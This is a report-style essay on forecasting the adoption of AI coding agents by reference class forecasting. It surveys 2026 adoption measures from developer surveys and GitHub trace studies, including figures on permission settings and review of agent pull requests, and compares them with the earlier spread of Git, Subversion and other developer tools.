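# Forecasting the Spread of Coding Agents from the Adoption Histories of Earlier Developer Tools

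## Coding agents and the method of reference class forecasting

A coding agent is an artificial intelligence system that writes, runs and changes software with limited human direction. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug, and the agent searches the code, edits it, runs the tests and returns a finished change. These agents became common in the first half of 2025. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of them in 128,018 projects on GitHub, the main website where programmers store and share code. They estimated that 22% to 29% of the projects had adopted a coding agent by February 2026.

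Bank supervisors, security teams and insurers need to know how much further coding agents will spread, how fast, and through which kinds of firm. A supervisor who wants rules on machine-written code, for example, needs to know whether banks will rely on agents in two years or in ten. Psychologists have warned since the 1970s that forecasts based only on the details of a case tend to be wrong, usually because they are too optimistic. For coding agents, those details include how good they are, how quickly they improve and what they cost. Reference class forecasting instead bases the forecast on what happened in similar cases, which here are earlier tools that programmers adopted, such as version control, code editors, continuous integration and cloud computing.

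### How a coding agent works

Robbes and colleagues define a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, and aims to complete a given goal. The loop is what separates agents from earlier assistants such as the first versions of GitHub Copilot, which suggested the next line or block while a person typed. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, set out the steps for Codex, the agent made by OpenAI, where Bolin is an engineer:

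1. The user types a task. The agent program combines it with standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text, the prompt.
2. The program sends the prompt to the model, which generates a reply.
3. The reply contains either a final message for the user or a tool call, meaning a structured request to do something outside the model, such as opening a file or running a command.
4. If there is a tool call, the program carries it out and adds the result to the prompt.
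5. The longer prompt goes back to the model, and the cycle repeats until a reply arrives with no tool call in it.

A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one task. To add a feature, for example, it might first read through the code base to find the relevant files, then edit until the program compiles, using each error message to guide the next edit, and then keep editing until the tests pass.

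The model only produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness, carries out every action on the user's machine and can pause for a person's approval first. Its settings range from requiring the developer's approval for each edit and command to accepting every tool call. With automatic acceptance, the developer sees nothing until the agent submits a pull request, a proposed change that somebody reviews before it joins the main code.

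Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has moved along this range. *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a cautious default that required approval for every file write and shell command, so users could not start a large task and walk away. Auto mode lets Claude make those decisions, while automatic safeguards check actions before they run. Anthropic later made it the default on several plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users rejected only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude submitted for approval, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. The 3% rate could mean that nearly all the requests were harmless or that people had stopped reading them, and the much higher rate for plans makes the second explanation hard to dismiss. In either case, two firms that both "use Claude Code" may have delegated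 very different amounts of authority, so a forecast has to specify which kind of use it covers.

### Four earlier tools

Version control software records every change to a code base, so that several people can work on the same files, combine their changes and undo mistakes. Git is the dominant system. A coding agent's edits enter a project as Git commits, just as a human programmer's do.

An integrated development environment, or IDE, is a code editor with built-in tools for running and debugging programs. Most developers spend their day in one, and many now encounter coding agents there as a panel or extension. A programmer who switches editors has to give up some habits, but other people rarely have to change anything.

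Continuous integration (CI) automatically builds and tests a project's code each time someone submits a change. Like a coding agent, it does unattended work that people used to do by hand, and the team has to decide how far to trust the result. Agents also do better in projects that use CI, because they can use failing tests to work out what to fix.

Cloud computing means renting servers, storage and software over the internet instead of owning them. A firm that moved to the cloud had to store its code and data on another company's machines, and its lawyers and security staff had to agree. Most coding agents raise the same issue, because their models run on the supplier's servers.

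The four also differ in who decides to adopt them, which affects how fast they spread. *Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 2003) distinguishes choices that individuals make alone, choices that a group makes by consensus, and choices that a few people with authority make for everyone. A developer can often pick an editor alone, a team has to agree on version control and CI, and executives usually sign the cloud contract. Rogers found that individuals decide faster than groups, and that decisions from above generally produce the fastest adoption, although people may quietly work around them. He added a mixed case in which individuals can choose only after their organisation has made a prior decision. A programmer at a bank who wants a coding agent often has to wait for such a decision, while one at a five-person startup can install it right away.

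### The outside view

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report for the US Defense Department on how experts predict, distinguishes two kinds of information. Singular information describes the case at hand, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Distributional information describes how similar cases turned out, such as how many copies novels usually sell. Kahneman and Tversky, both psychologists, argued that people rely mostly on singular information, even when it is limited and unreliable.

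A building is finished on time only if no delivery runs late, no one strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance that at least one occurs may be large. People tend to underestimate that chance, and so underestimate how long the project will take. Kahneman and Tversky called this the "planning fallacy". They proposed asking how long similar projects usually take instead of listing what might go wrong.

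*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells an example from Kahneman's own experience on a team writing a high-school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert about comparable teams. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He had known this when he wrote down his own estimate but had not used it. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

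Later writers use "inside view" for a forecast based on the details of the case and "outside view" for one based on the record of similar cases. Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. The forecaster picks a class of past cases, collects the distribution of their outcomes, places the new case in that distribution, and then adjusts the forecast.

Choosing a reference class involves a trade-off. For a book, Kahneman and Tversky considered other books by the same author, books on the same topic, and hardcover novels in general. A wide class provides plenty of data, but its cases may have little in common with the new one. The cases in a narrow class are more similar, but the new case may fall outside their range. "Developer tools" is a fairly narrow class, and with only four members it can give only a rough distribution.

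The forecaster then adjusts the average for the details of the case, but only as far as their predictive accuracy justifies. Kahneman and Tversky imagined an expert who expects a manuscript to sell 12,000 copies when books of its type average 4,000. Asked to pick the better seller from pairs of manuscripts, the expert would be right 80% of the time. This equals 0.6 on a scale where zero is random guessing and one is perfect foresight. The expert should therefore move 60% of the way from the average to the original estimate, which gives 8,800 copies. An expert with no record of telling good sellers from poor ones should forecast the average.

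The same reasoning applies to the range around a forecast. When people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value, the value typically fell outside more than a quarter of the time. Kahneman and Tversky's correction starts from the spread of the whole class and narrows it only as far as the forecaster's skill justifies. The narrowing is usually small. For example, a correlation of 0.4 between past predictions and outcomes reduces the range by only 8%. Nobody yet has a long record of predicting the spread of coding agents, so the range for them should be nearly as wide as the spread among the earlier tools.

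Flyvbjerg, a scholar of large projects, brought the method into public works. Rail projects had cost on average 44.7% more than forecast, and roads 20.4% more, with no improvement over the 70 years of data. In 2004 the UK Department for Transport began to require promoters to raise their cost estimates by percentages, called uplifts, drawn from such records. The reference class for roads contained 172 completed projects, and a promoter who wanted an 80% chance of staying within budget had to add 32% to the estimate. Reviewers then applied the rail uplifts to a proposed Edinburgh tram line. Its promoter had budgeted about £320 million, including allowances. Based on past projects, the line needed a budget of £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within it and £400 million for an 80% chance. Promoters could use a smaller uplift only if they had evidence that they estimated costs better than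 their predecessors. For IT systems, the category closest to software, the guidance gave a range of uplifts from 10% to 200% but no distribution.

Flyvbjerg blamed these errors on honest optimism and on deliberate misstatement by people who wanted their project approved. Both can affect forecasts about coding agents, since many of the most prominent predictions come from companies that sell them. Past outcomes are harder to distort than claims about a product, although a forecaster can still choose a reference class that makes the product look good.

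The evidence that the method works is favourable but modest. Kahneman and Tversky said that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure. In a later experiment that Flyvbjerg describes, new college students on average expected to do better than 84% of their peers. A second group, asked first about their own and their peers' entrance scores, gave ratings 20% lower, which was still too high. Flyvbjerg also concedes that the outside view can miss outcomes without precedent, and that a good reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies, which is the main worry about applying the method to coding agents.

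When cases look too different to compare, Kahneman and Tversky suggested changing the quantity being forecast as a partial solution. For example, development costs in two unrelated industries are hard to compare, but projects in both can be compared by the percentage they go over budget. Similarly, the number of Git users is hard to compare with spending on cloud servers, but the adoption of both follows a path over time, from the first few adopters to nearly all the eventual ones.

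### The S-curve

Most innovations spread in a similar way. A few people adopt early, then each year brings more new adopters than the last, and then growth slows because few people remain who have not adopted. Plotted over time, the total number of adopters forms a stretched S that flattens near a ceiling, the share of the population that will ever adopt.

The standard example is the adoption of hybrid seed corn by Iowa farmers, which the sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross studied in two communities. Rogers gives their figures. By 1933, five years after the first farmers planted it, 10% had adopted it. At that pace the rest would have needed another 45 years. Three years later the share was 40%, and by 1941 all but 2 of the 259 farmers had adopted it. A straight line through the early years of an S-curve greatly underestimates later adoption, while one through the steep middle overestimates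 it.

Rogers sorted adopters into five groups by when they adopt: innovators, early adopters, the early majority, the late majority and laggards. *Adopters of New Farm Ideas*, a bulletin by Bohlen, Coughenour, Rogers and colleagues, gives rough sizes for these groups among American farmers. About one in forty was an innovator, one in eight was an early adopter, seven in ten belonged to the two majorities, and perhaps one in six was a laggard. Innovators were more willing to borrow money and take risks, and they often dealt with scientists directly, while late adopters relied on neighbours who had already tried the idea. Innovators also had larger farms and higher incomes, so a forecaster should be wary of assuming that small startups always adopt first. The labels only reflect when people adopt, so calling a hospital a laggard doesn't explain why it adopted late.

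The economist Zvi Griliches tried to explain the spread of the same crop. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted S-curves to the records of American states and farming districts, and described each curve by when it started, how steeply it rose and where it levelled off. A plainer account, *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960), dated each area's start from the year when hybrids covered 10% of its corn land. Parts of Iowa reached that level in 1936, and parts of Alabama only after 1948. Alabama started later partly because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region, and good ones for the South did not appear until the mid-1940s.

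Iowa farmers went from 10% to 90% adoption of hybrid corn faster than Alabama farmers did. Griliches attributed most such differences to profit. Hybrids yielded about 15% to 20% more almost everywhere, but that percentage meant more bushels on rich land and more money on a farm with many acres of corn. Profit also explained why adoption levelled off close to 100% in most of the Corn Belt but at 30% to 60% in the dry western areas, where hybrid seed was profitable only on the better or irrigated land. For software, this suggests checking whether a sector that is slow to adopt has a product that fits its needs, and how much it would gain, before blaming its culture.

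Hybrid corn also shows why "adoption" needs a careful definition. Almost no farmer planted a whole crop with the new seed at first. Most tried about an acre and took three or four years to switch completely. In Ryan and Gross's two communities, 40% of farmers had adopted hybrid corn by 1936, when some parts of Iowa had only just reached 10% of their corn land planted with it. The comparison is loose because the areas do not match exactly, but people can clearly take years to go from trying a tool to relying on it.

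Griliches later wrote that he had not been entirely happy with his model, in which time itself seemed to drive adoption. In an appendix to his thesis, he had explored another in which the seed's improving quality and falling price drove it. His concern matters more for software, because a coding agent may change several times during the year that a large firm spends deciding whether to allow it.

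## Deciding what counts as adoption, and where coding agents stand in 2026

Estimates of the use of coding agents in 2026 range from about 20% to 90%. Most of the difference comes from what each source counted, and some from whom it reached. A forecaster has to choose a measure before collecting any adoption history, because an adoption speed calculated from a survey of developers is hard to compare with one calculated from a count of projects.

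### Three measures and four units

Breadth of adoption is the share of developers, projects or firms that use a tool at all. Depth is how much of an adopter's work goes through the tool. An Iowa farmer who planted one acre of hybrid corn counted fully towards breadth but added little depth. Delegated authority is what an agent may do without a person's approval, such as running commands, merging code or deploying it. Hybrid corn had no equivalent, and most earlier developer tools had only a weak one.

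Depth of use and delegated authority can diverge. A developer who lets an agent fix one small bug a month and never looks at the result uses it very little but gives it a lot of authority. Another developer might have an agent draft everything and then read every line, which is deep use with little delegated authority.

The adoption rate also depends on whether the unit counted is a developer, a project, a pull request or a firm. Suppose that 10% of developers use an agent, independently of colleagues. If a project or firm counts as an adopter when at least one of its developers uses an agent, adoption is about 65% among ten-developer projects (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and nearly 100% among firms with 100 developers. In practice, colleagues copy each other, so users cluster and the project figure would be somewhat lower.

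Counts of adopting firms are the easiest to inflate. In their study of GitHub, Robbes and colleagues found files belonging to coding agents in 25.80% of Microsoft's 938 projects and in 2.27%, or three, of the 132 run by HashiCorp, another software company. If one project is enough to count as adoption, both firms have adopted. Counts of pull requests give the most weight to the heaviest users. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), a commercial index, found an average of 10.3 recent pull requests per person for the agent Devin and 1.4 for Claude Code.

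By this arithmetic, adoption should look higher among projects than among developers. The published figures show the opposite, so there must be large differences in who was counted and how well the counting worked.

### What developers report

The highest figure comes from JetBrains, which makes code editors and sells its own AI tools. Its *AI Coding Agents* reports that in May to July 2026, 90% of more than 15,000 professional developers surveyed worldwide used coding agents at work at least weekly, and 68% used them daily. Claude Code was the most widely used tool, at 39%, ahead of GitHub Copilot at 21% and Codex at 16%. JetBrains set regional quotas based on the estimated number of developers in each region, then reweighted the answers by region, employment status, programming language and familiarity with JetBrains products. Weighting can correct for known imbalances, but keen users of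 new tools may also be more willing to answer questions about them.

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, got much lower numbers a few weeks earlier. In a short survey in late April 2026, it asked 1,100 developers and other working professionals, "Are you using AI agents in your work (development or otherwise)?" Some 59% said yes, including 37% who used them daily and 13% weekly, according to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash*. A year earlier, 31% used agents, including 14% who used them daily, according to *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), which reports results from Stack Overflow's annual survey, which drew more than 49,000 developers.

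Use at least once a week was 90% in the JetBrains survey and 50% in Stack Overflow's. Chance cannot explain the gap, since a random sample of 1,100 would normally be within about three points of the true figure. Differences in respondents' jobs explain little of it. Stack Overflow's respondents included students, researchers and executives, but even among its full-stack developers, who work on every layer of an application, only 51% used agents at least weekly.

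Wording may explain some of the gap, since people might call the same product an agent in one survey and an assistant in another. Another 16% of Stack Overflow respondents said they used AI tools that were not autonomous, and counting all of them as agent users would raise Stack Overflow's total to 75%. The rest of the gap probably reflects differences in who chose to answer, plus some growth between April and July.

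Between Stack Overflow's two surveys, agent use rose from 31% to 59%, while the share of respondents who used no AI tools also rose, from 14% to 21%. Some people may have stopped using AI, but a change in who responded seems likelier. The rise in agent use is therefore only a rough guide to growth.

In the 2025 DORA survey, run by Google's DevOps Research and Assessment team, 61% of respondents said they never used AI in agent mode. At most 39% did, which is not far from Stack Overflow's 31% for the same year.

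Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) has a much larger sample than the April survey, with 30,903 responses from 169 countries, but is hard to compare with earlier years because its questions changed. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) reports that until 2025 Stack Overflow asked about AI tools in people's "development process". In 2026 it asked about "AI tools or AI agents" in their role at work, and no longer asked whether they were developers by profession. Our World in Data counts anyone who ticked any kind of AI tool, including chat tools, so its series tracks AI use in general and can't be used to measure the use of coding agents. It also warns that respondents are volunteers, whom Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list.

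### Finding agents by the traces they leave

Many agents leave marks in the code they work on, and a researcher can search for these in public projects without asking anyone. Robbes and colleagues compiled a list of marks for 63 agents, of four kinds:

- files that configure or instruct an agent, such as CLAUDE.md, which holds a project's instructions for Claude Code
- commits (saved sets of changes) that name an agent as author or co-author
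- branches, or parallel lines of work, whose names follow an agent's convention
- pull requests with an agent's name as a label

They searched GitHub projects that had at least ten stars (bookmarks from other users), 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and some activity in the three months before late August 2025. They left out copies of other projects. The searches ran in February 2026, and the estimate took five steps:

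1. Of 128,018 projects, 12,861 contained agent files. Another 2,606 showed no such file but listed one in .gitignore, where developers name files that Git should keep out of the shared project. Together that made 15,467 projects, or 12.08%.
2. That left 112,551 projects without file traces. Of these, 12,951 had commits that the researchers could trace to an agent, either directly or through a pull request.
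3. Adding the two groups gave 28,418 projects, or 22.20%. This is the lower estimate.
4. Of the 15,467 projects already identified by their files, only 9,440 also had traceable agent commits. The commit search therefore found about 61% of the adopters known from files.
5. If it also found 61% of the adopters without files, their true number was 12,951 divided by 0.6103, or about 21,220. Adding the 15,467 gave roughly 36,687 projects, or 28.66%. This is the upper estimate.

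Biologists use the same arithmetic to count fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, take a second, and estimate the total from the share of the second catch that is marked. The method assumes that the two samples are independent, which may not be true here. A developer who keeps agent files out of a project may also switch off the marks that agents leave on commits, in which case the true figure is above 28.66%. But some projects with an agent file and no agent commits may have tried an agent once and dropped it. The commit search would then have missed fewer projects than the calculation implies, and the upper estimate would be too high. Robbes and colleagues call the estimate a very rough approximation.

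False matches are a smaller problem. Two researchers checked random samples of about 400 files, 400 commits and 400 pull requests. None of the files was a clear false match, although 4% were borderline. About 2% of the commits and one pull request were false matches. Missed use is probably much more common, because developers can turn off the marks with a setting or commit an agent's work themselves.

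Younger projects adopted coding agents far more often. Agent files appeared in 26.37% of the youngest tenth of projects, which were about a year old or less, and in 7.96% of the oldest tenth, which were more than a decade old. Larger projects also adopted more often. The rate rose from 6.94% in the smallest tenth by lines of code to about 16% in the largest.

Depth can be measured as the share of a project's commits since adoption that involved an agent. Among projects with agent files, 34.6% had no visible agent commits, and 18.8% had them in more than a fifth of their commits. Larger projects were more likely to have adopted agents, but agents accounted for a smaller share of their commits. This would be expected when whole projects are counted as adopters, since a larger team is more likely to include someone who uses an agent, and that person's work is a smaller part of the total.

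### New projects

The list of projects dated from August 2025, so it left out anything started later. A follow-up paper, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), applied the same method in April 2026 to 12,794 newer projects and estimated that 71.83% to 76.15% had adopted coding agents. A fresh run on the older projects gave 26.46% to 32.89%. Among projects with agent files, 41.2% of the new ones had agents involved in more than a fifth of their commits, compared with 21.1% of the older ones.

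The figure for new projects is probably too high for new projects in general. To enter the sample, a project had to reach 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code within a few months, and Robbes and colleagues acknowledge that this is easier with an agent. The projects also don't each represent a different person, since one developer created more projects with agent traces during the period than Microsoft did.

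The depth figures, however, are probably too low. The typical commit that looked human added 10 lines of code in the older projects and 29 in the new ones. The researchers thought such a jump in human output implausible and suspected that many of these commits were unmarked agent work.

In the two samples combined, about 31% to 37% of 140,464 projects had adopted coding agents in April 2026. New projects make up only about one in eleven of these, but they raise the adoption rate by around four percentage points. The share of projects using agents will therefore keep rising as new projects replace old ones, even if no established team changes its habits.

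### How much a single kind of trace misses

Studies that look for only one kind of mark can be badly wrong. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched World of Code, an archive of more than 180 million public code repositories, using the versions from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026. They looked for dedicated agent accounts, signatures in commit messages, tags that developers add to their own names, and configuration files.

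A search of the October 2025 version for Claude Code's own account found 28,154 commits. Including commits with its signature in the message raised the total to 850,157, about 30 times as many. This is still a minimum, since it leaves out Claude Code commits that carry no mark.

Khosravani and Mockus also compared their commit data with AIDev, a collection of 932,791 agent pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. Codex had the most pull requests of any agent, 814,522, but only 843 identifiable commits. Claude Code had 850,157 commits but only 5,137 pull requests. The difference comes largely from how people run the two tools. Codex's work often reached a project through a pull request that GitHub compressed into a single commit, which erased the agent's name, while Claude Code usually signed its commits directly. Over the same months, the pull requests missed 79% of the projects where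 commits revealed Claude Code.

Counting pull requests rather than commits also changes what agents appear to do. New features made up 45% of Devin's pull requests whose titles gave a type of work, but only 21% of its commits.

Khosravani and Mockus describe the study by Robbes and colleagues as based on pull requests, but it also searched files and commits, so this problem affects it less. The two studies agree on a number that matters for the upper estimate. Khosravani and Mockus found Claude commits in 63.6% of the 21,078 projects with a Claude configuration file, close to the 61% that Robbes and colleagues found across all agents. This agreement makes the 61% more credible, but it cannot show that the rate also holds for projects without configuration files.

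The census's adoption rate also depends heavily on the denominator. Between December 2025 and April 2026, 315,426 projects had at least one commit from an identifiable agent. That is less than 0.2% of the archive's 180 million projects, but the archive includes abandoned projects, copies and experiments that nobody is working on. In projects with agent commits, agents' share of all commits, excluding routine bots, rose from 1.6% in December to 6.7% in March.

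### Agents' share of pull requests

According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), GitHub reported that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. Totals like this are a poor guide to how many a typical project receives. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida and Hou, 2026) analysed 25,264 finished pull requests by Copilot, Codex and Claude Code in 2,361 popular projects from May to July 2025. Every project in the sample had at least one, and the median project had only one or two in the three months.

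The averages were much higher because a few projects used agents very heavily. Projects with one to five contributors averaged 50.2 agent pull requests, against 5.6 for medium-sized projects and 6.7 for large ones. Multiplied by the number of projects in each group, these averages imply about 30,000 pull requests, more than the sample contains, so they are better read as a sign of skew than as exact figures. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), which draws on the same collection, also found uneven use, with only 404 of its 2,807 projects having ten or more agent pull requests over about seven months.

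Raida and Hou also report that small projects involve a larger share of their contributors in agent work. In 42% of all the projects, fewer than 5% of contributors took part. The difference between small and large projects comes partly from the method, which counted anyone who had ever committed to a project's main branch as a contributor. One participant is therefore 20% of a five-person project but only 1% of a project that 100 people have worked on over the years.

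More recent samples suggest that between a fifth and a third of public pull requests now carry a coding agent's mark. Amplifying examined 1,805 of the newest ones on GitHub, most recently on 31 October 2026, and found an agent's mark on 21%. Bots that update software dependencies accounted for another 8.4%. Across 32 programming languages over the whole of October, Amplifying found that the agents' share was 30.1%. The smaller sample came from only two windows of time, which may not have been typical.

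Even the upper end of that range probably understates use. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say AI writes at least 75% of their new code. The comparison is loose, because these are the companies' own figures for private code and they measure lines of code rather than pull requests. Robbes and colleagues found a more direct sign that some agent use leaves no visible marks. Projects about language models had agent files unusually often but no more visible agent commits than other adopters. Robbes and colleagues suggested that these developers may know how to change the settings that leave marks.

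Some projects have also stopped using pull requests. Zed, which makes a code editor, turned them off for its tool Delta, where developers and agents review and combine changes in a shared conversation. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* points out that such projects disappear from every sample of new pull requests. If heavy users of agents are the first to give up pull requests, the samples will miss more and more of them.

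### What agents do without approval

The evidence on delegated authority is the weakest because permission settings usually sit on a developer's own machine. In Stack Overflow's April survey, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely unattended, and 60% said they blocked them from making system changes without approval. Developers may overstate their caution, and Anthropic's records offer a partial test. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, but this figure counts sessions rather than people, and heavy users start more sessions.

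Reviews of agents' pull requests provide another clue, but the studies disagree:

- *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* found that 24.2% of 33,596 agent pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 received a formal review. Someone other than the account that opened them had reviewed or commented on 39.7%.
- *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share with no review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the 14% for human pull requests. All the projects in its sample already had agent pull requests.
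- Amplifying found that only 44% of 268 agent pull requests merged between 30 July and 28 August 2026 had a human reviewer other than the author. It left out small personal projects, where people often merge their own work.

Even allowing for the small sample, Amplifying's 56% without a human reviewer is far above 12%. The two studies covered different projects and months, and Amplifying counted only reviews by people. Data from companies suggest that review is under strain. Faros AI, a developer analytics vendor, compared each customer's periods of lowest and highest AI use, covering 22,000 developers in all. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* reports that Faros found pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%. Some of that rise may reflect a larger number of pull requests.

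A developer may have read an agent's code even when the pull request shows no review. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code usually open pull requests from the account of the developer who started them, and that developer may have checked the code first. In 78.9% of the pull requests that Raida and Hou classified, one person both reviewed the agent's work and changed it. Usually no second person was involved, which matters most in firms whose rules require one.

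### Reconciling the figures

The survey and project figures can both be roughly right. Professional developers do much of their work in private code that public counts miss, often with a subscription their employer pays for. Open-source developers may have to pay for their own, and Robbes and colleagues think use is probably higher in industry for that reason. The table shows what each source measured and whether it is likely to be too high or too low as an estimate of the measure named.

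| Source and date | What it measures | Figure | Whom or what it misses | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JetBrains, May–July 2026 | Breadth: professional developers using agents weekly | 90% | Developers who ignore surveys about tools | Too high |
| Stack Overflow, April 2026 | Breadth: workers using AI agents of any kind | 59% | People outside the site's audience | Unclear |
| DORA survey, 2025 | Breadth: respondents who ever use agent mode | At most 39% | Everyone who started later | Too low for 2026 |
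| Robbes and colleagues, February 2026 | Breadth: established public projects | 22–29% | Private projects and unmarked use | Too low |
| Robbes and colleagues, April 2026 | Breadth: new public projects | 72–76% | New projects that are small or slow to grow | Too high |
| Khosravani and Mockus, March 2026 | Depth: agents' share of commits in projects with agent commits | 6.7% | Unmarked commits | Too low |
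| Raida and Hou, May–July 2025 | Depth: agent pull requests in a typical adopting project | 1–2 in three months | Agents that commit directly, and later growth | Too low for 2026 |
| Amplifying, October 2026 | Depth: share of public pull requests with an agent's mark | 21–30% | Private projects and unmarked use | Too low |
| Stack Overflow, April 2026 | Authority: people who rarely or never let agents run unattended | 63% | People outside the site's audience | Probably too high |
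| Amplifying, July–August 2026 | Authority: merged agent pull requests with no second person reviewing | 56% | Private firms, and authors who check the work themselves | Too high as a sign of no oversight |

It is safe to say that well over half of professional developers use coding agents as of late 2026, and the true share could be close to 90%. Among established public projects, the share is probably nearer a third. A forecast should compare each figure with the history of an earlier tool measured the same way, developer surveys with developer surveys and project counts with project counts. If JetBrains is right, the share of professional developers who use agents has little room left to grow, and the open questions for a bank supervisor or an insurer are how much of the work agents will do and how much of it people will still approve.

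## How version control and code editors spread

Git took eight to ten years from its release in 2005 to reach most programmers. Visual Studio Code, a free editor that Microsoft released in 2015, took about four. Both histories rest mainly on surveys that ask programmers which tools they use, so they measure what share of programmers use each tool, as the surveys of agent use do.

### Git and Subversion from 2005 to 2022

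Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, wrote Git after the Linux developers lost free use of BitKeeper, a commercial version control system. Most version control systems then, including the popular Subversion, kept the code on one central server. With Git, every developer has a copy of the project and its history, and can record changes offline and merge them with other people's work later. In Welcome to the Jungle's *The History of Git* (2020), Torvalds says he did not expect its success.

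The first yearly figures come from the Eclipse Foundation, which maintains the Eclipse editor and surveyed visitors to its website. *The Open Source Developer Report* (2009) gives the results from that spring, when 1,481 people responded. The question was about the one system they mainly used. The later Eclipse figures in the table come from the Foundation's summaries: *Trends from the Eclipse Community Survey* (2010), *Trends from the Eclipse Community Survey 2011* (2011), *Eclipse Community Survey Result for 2012* (2012), *Eclipse Community Survey Results for 2013* (2013) and *Eclipse Community Survey 2014 Results* (2014). Welcome to the Jungle compiled the Stack Overflow figures for 2015 and 2018, and the 2022 figure comes from Stack Overflow's *Beyond Git*.

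| Year | Survey | Git | Subversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Eclipse, one main system | 2.4% | 57.5% |
| 2010 | Eclipse, one main system | 6.8% | 58.3% |
| 2011 | Eclipse, one main system | 12.8%, including GitHub | 51.3% |
| 2012 | Eclipse, one main system | 27%, including GitHub | Still first |
| 2013 | Eclipse, one main system | 1.5 points behind Subversion, including GitHub | Still first |
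| 2014 | Eclipse, one main system | 33.3%, or 42.9% including GitHub | 30.7% |
| 2015 | Stack Overflow, every system used | 69.3% | 36.9% |
| 2018 | Stack Overflow, every system used | 88.4% | 16.6% |
| 2022 | Stack Overflow, every system used | 93% | Small minority |

In 2012 the Eclipse Foundation began to list GitHub as a separate answer from Git, although GitHub hosts Git projects and its users are Git users. Adding the two together keeps the series comparable and helps to date when Git overtook Subversion. Our World in Data made a similar adjustment when, in 2025, Stack Overflow stopped asking whether people used AI tools and started asking how often. It counted every frequency as a yes. In 2014 Git alone led Subversion by 2.6 points, which chance could easily produce among the 876 respondents recorded in the Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Community Survey 2014* (2014). Git and GitHub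 together led by 12 points that year, after trailing Subversion in 2013.

Git's rise from 43% in the 2014 Eclipse survey to 69% in Stack Overflow's 2015 survey does not represent a year's growth, because the surveys asked different questions. Eclipse respondents named one main system, while Stack Overflow's could choose several, so a developer who used Subversion at work and Git at home would count towards both. The six systems in Stack Overflow's 2015 results drew 134 answers for every 100 respondents, which means many people used Git alongside something else. The 2014 figure also looks low beside JRebel's *Java Tools and Technologies Landscape for 2014* (2014), which put Git at 69% that spring among Java developers, the group that made up most of the Eclipse respondents. Git gained about ten points a year in the Eclipse series between 2011 and 2014, so the 26-point gap equals about two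 and a half years of growth at that rate.

Survey results depend on who answers as much as on how the question is worded. In CodeProject's *What Source Code Control systems do you use?* (2012), a poll on a programmers' website, 16.5% ticked Git, compared with 27% in the Eclipse survey a few months earlier. The CodeProject voters leaned towards Microsoft's tools, with 26% ticking Team Foundation Server and 20% Visual SourceSafe. Forrester (2010) surveyed 1,298 readers of the programming magazine *Dr. Dobb's* in 2009, of whom 45% worked mainly in Microsoft's Visual Studio. A third of the readers surveyed mainly used Subversion, compared with 57.5% in the Eclipse survey that year. None of these samples is random, so Git's early share is best given as a range about ten to twenty-five points wide.

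In 2010, Git managed 11% of the 238,000 projects tracked by Open Hub, a directory of public code. RedMonk's *DVCS and Git Usage in 2015* (2015) tracks the combined share of all distributed systems, of which Git was by far the largest. That share rose from 32% in 2012 to 43% in 2013, then stayed about the same, at 42% in 2014 and 43% in 2015. The 2013 jump may be partly due to the new hosting sites that Open Hub had begun to cover.

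The plateau probably reflects abandoned projects, which never change systems. RedMonk, an analyst firm, suspected that Open Hub contained many of them. Open Hub had added only 9,671 projects in the last year, out of more than 683,000. If all of them had used Git, its share would have risen by about one percentage point, and it rose by 0.75. In 2015, 69% of Stack Overflow's respondents already used Git, but anyone reading the Open Hub chart might have concluded that it was levelling off below half. Older projects also hold down the measured share of coding agents, which Robbes and colleagues found far more often in new projects than in established ones.

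### First adoption and replacement

These figures combine two kinds of adoption. Some teams adopted version control for the first time, while others replaced an existing system with a better one. These may happen at different speeds, because a team replacing a system has to move old records and change its habits, while a first-time adopter has to see why it needs version control.

After 2009, Git spread among professionals mostly by replacing other version control systems. From 2010 to 2014, Git and GitHub together gained 36 percentage points in the Eclipse survey, and Subversion lost nearly 28. In the CodeProject poll, only 6.7% reported "a manual system", such as keeping dated copies of a folder. Subversion had earlier displaced CVS in the same way. DevX's *Git is the new Subversion* says CVS, a free system from the mid-1980s, was the default until Subversion began taking off around 2002.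 In 2009, Subversion had 57.5% of Eclipse respondents and CVS still had 20%.

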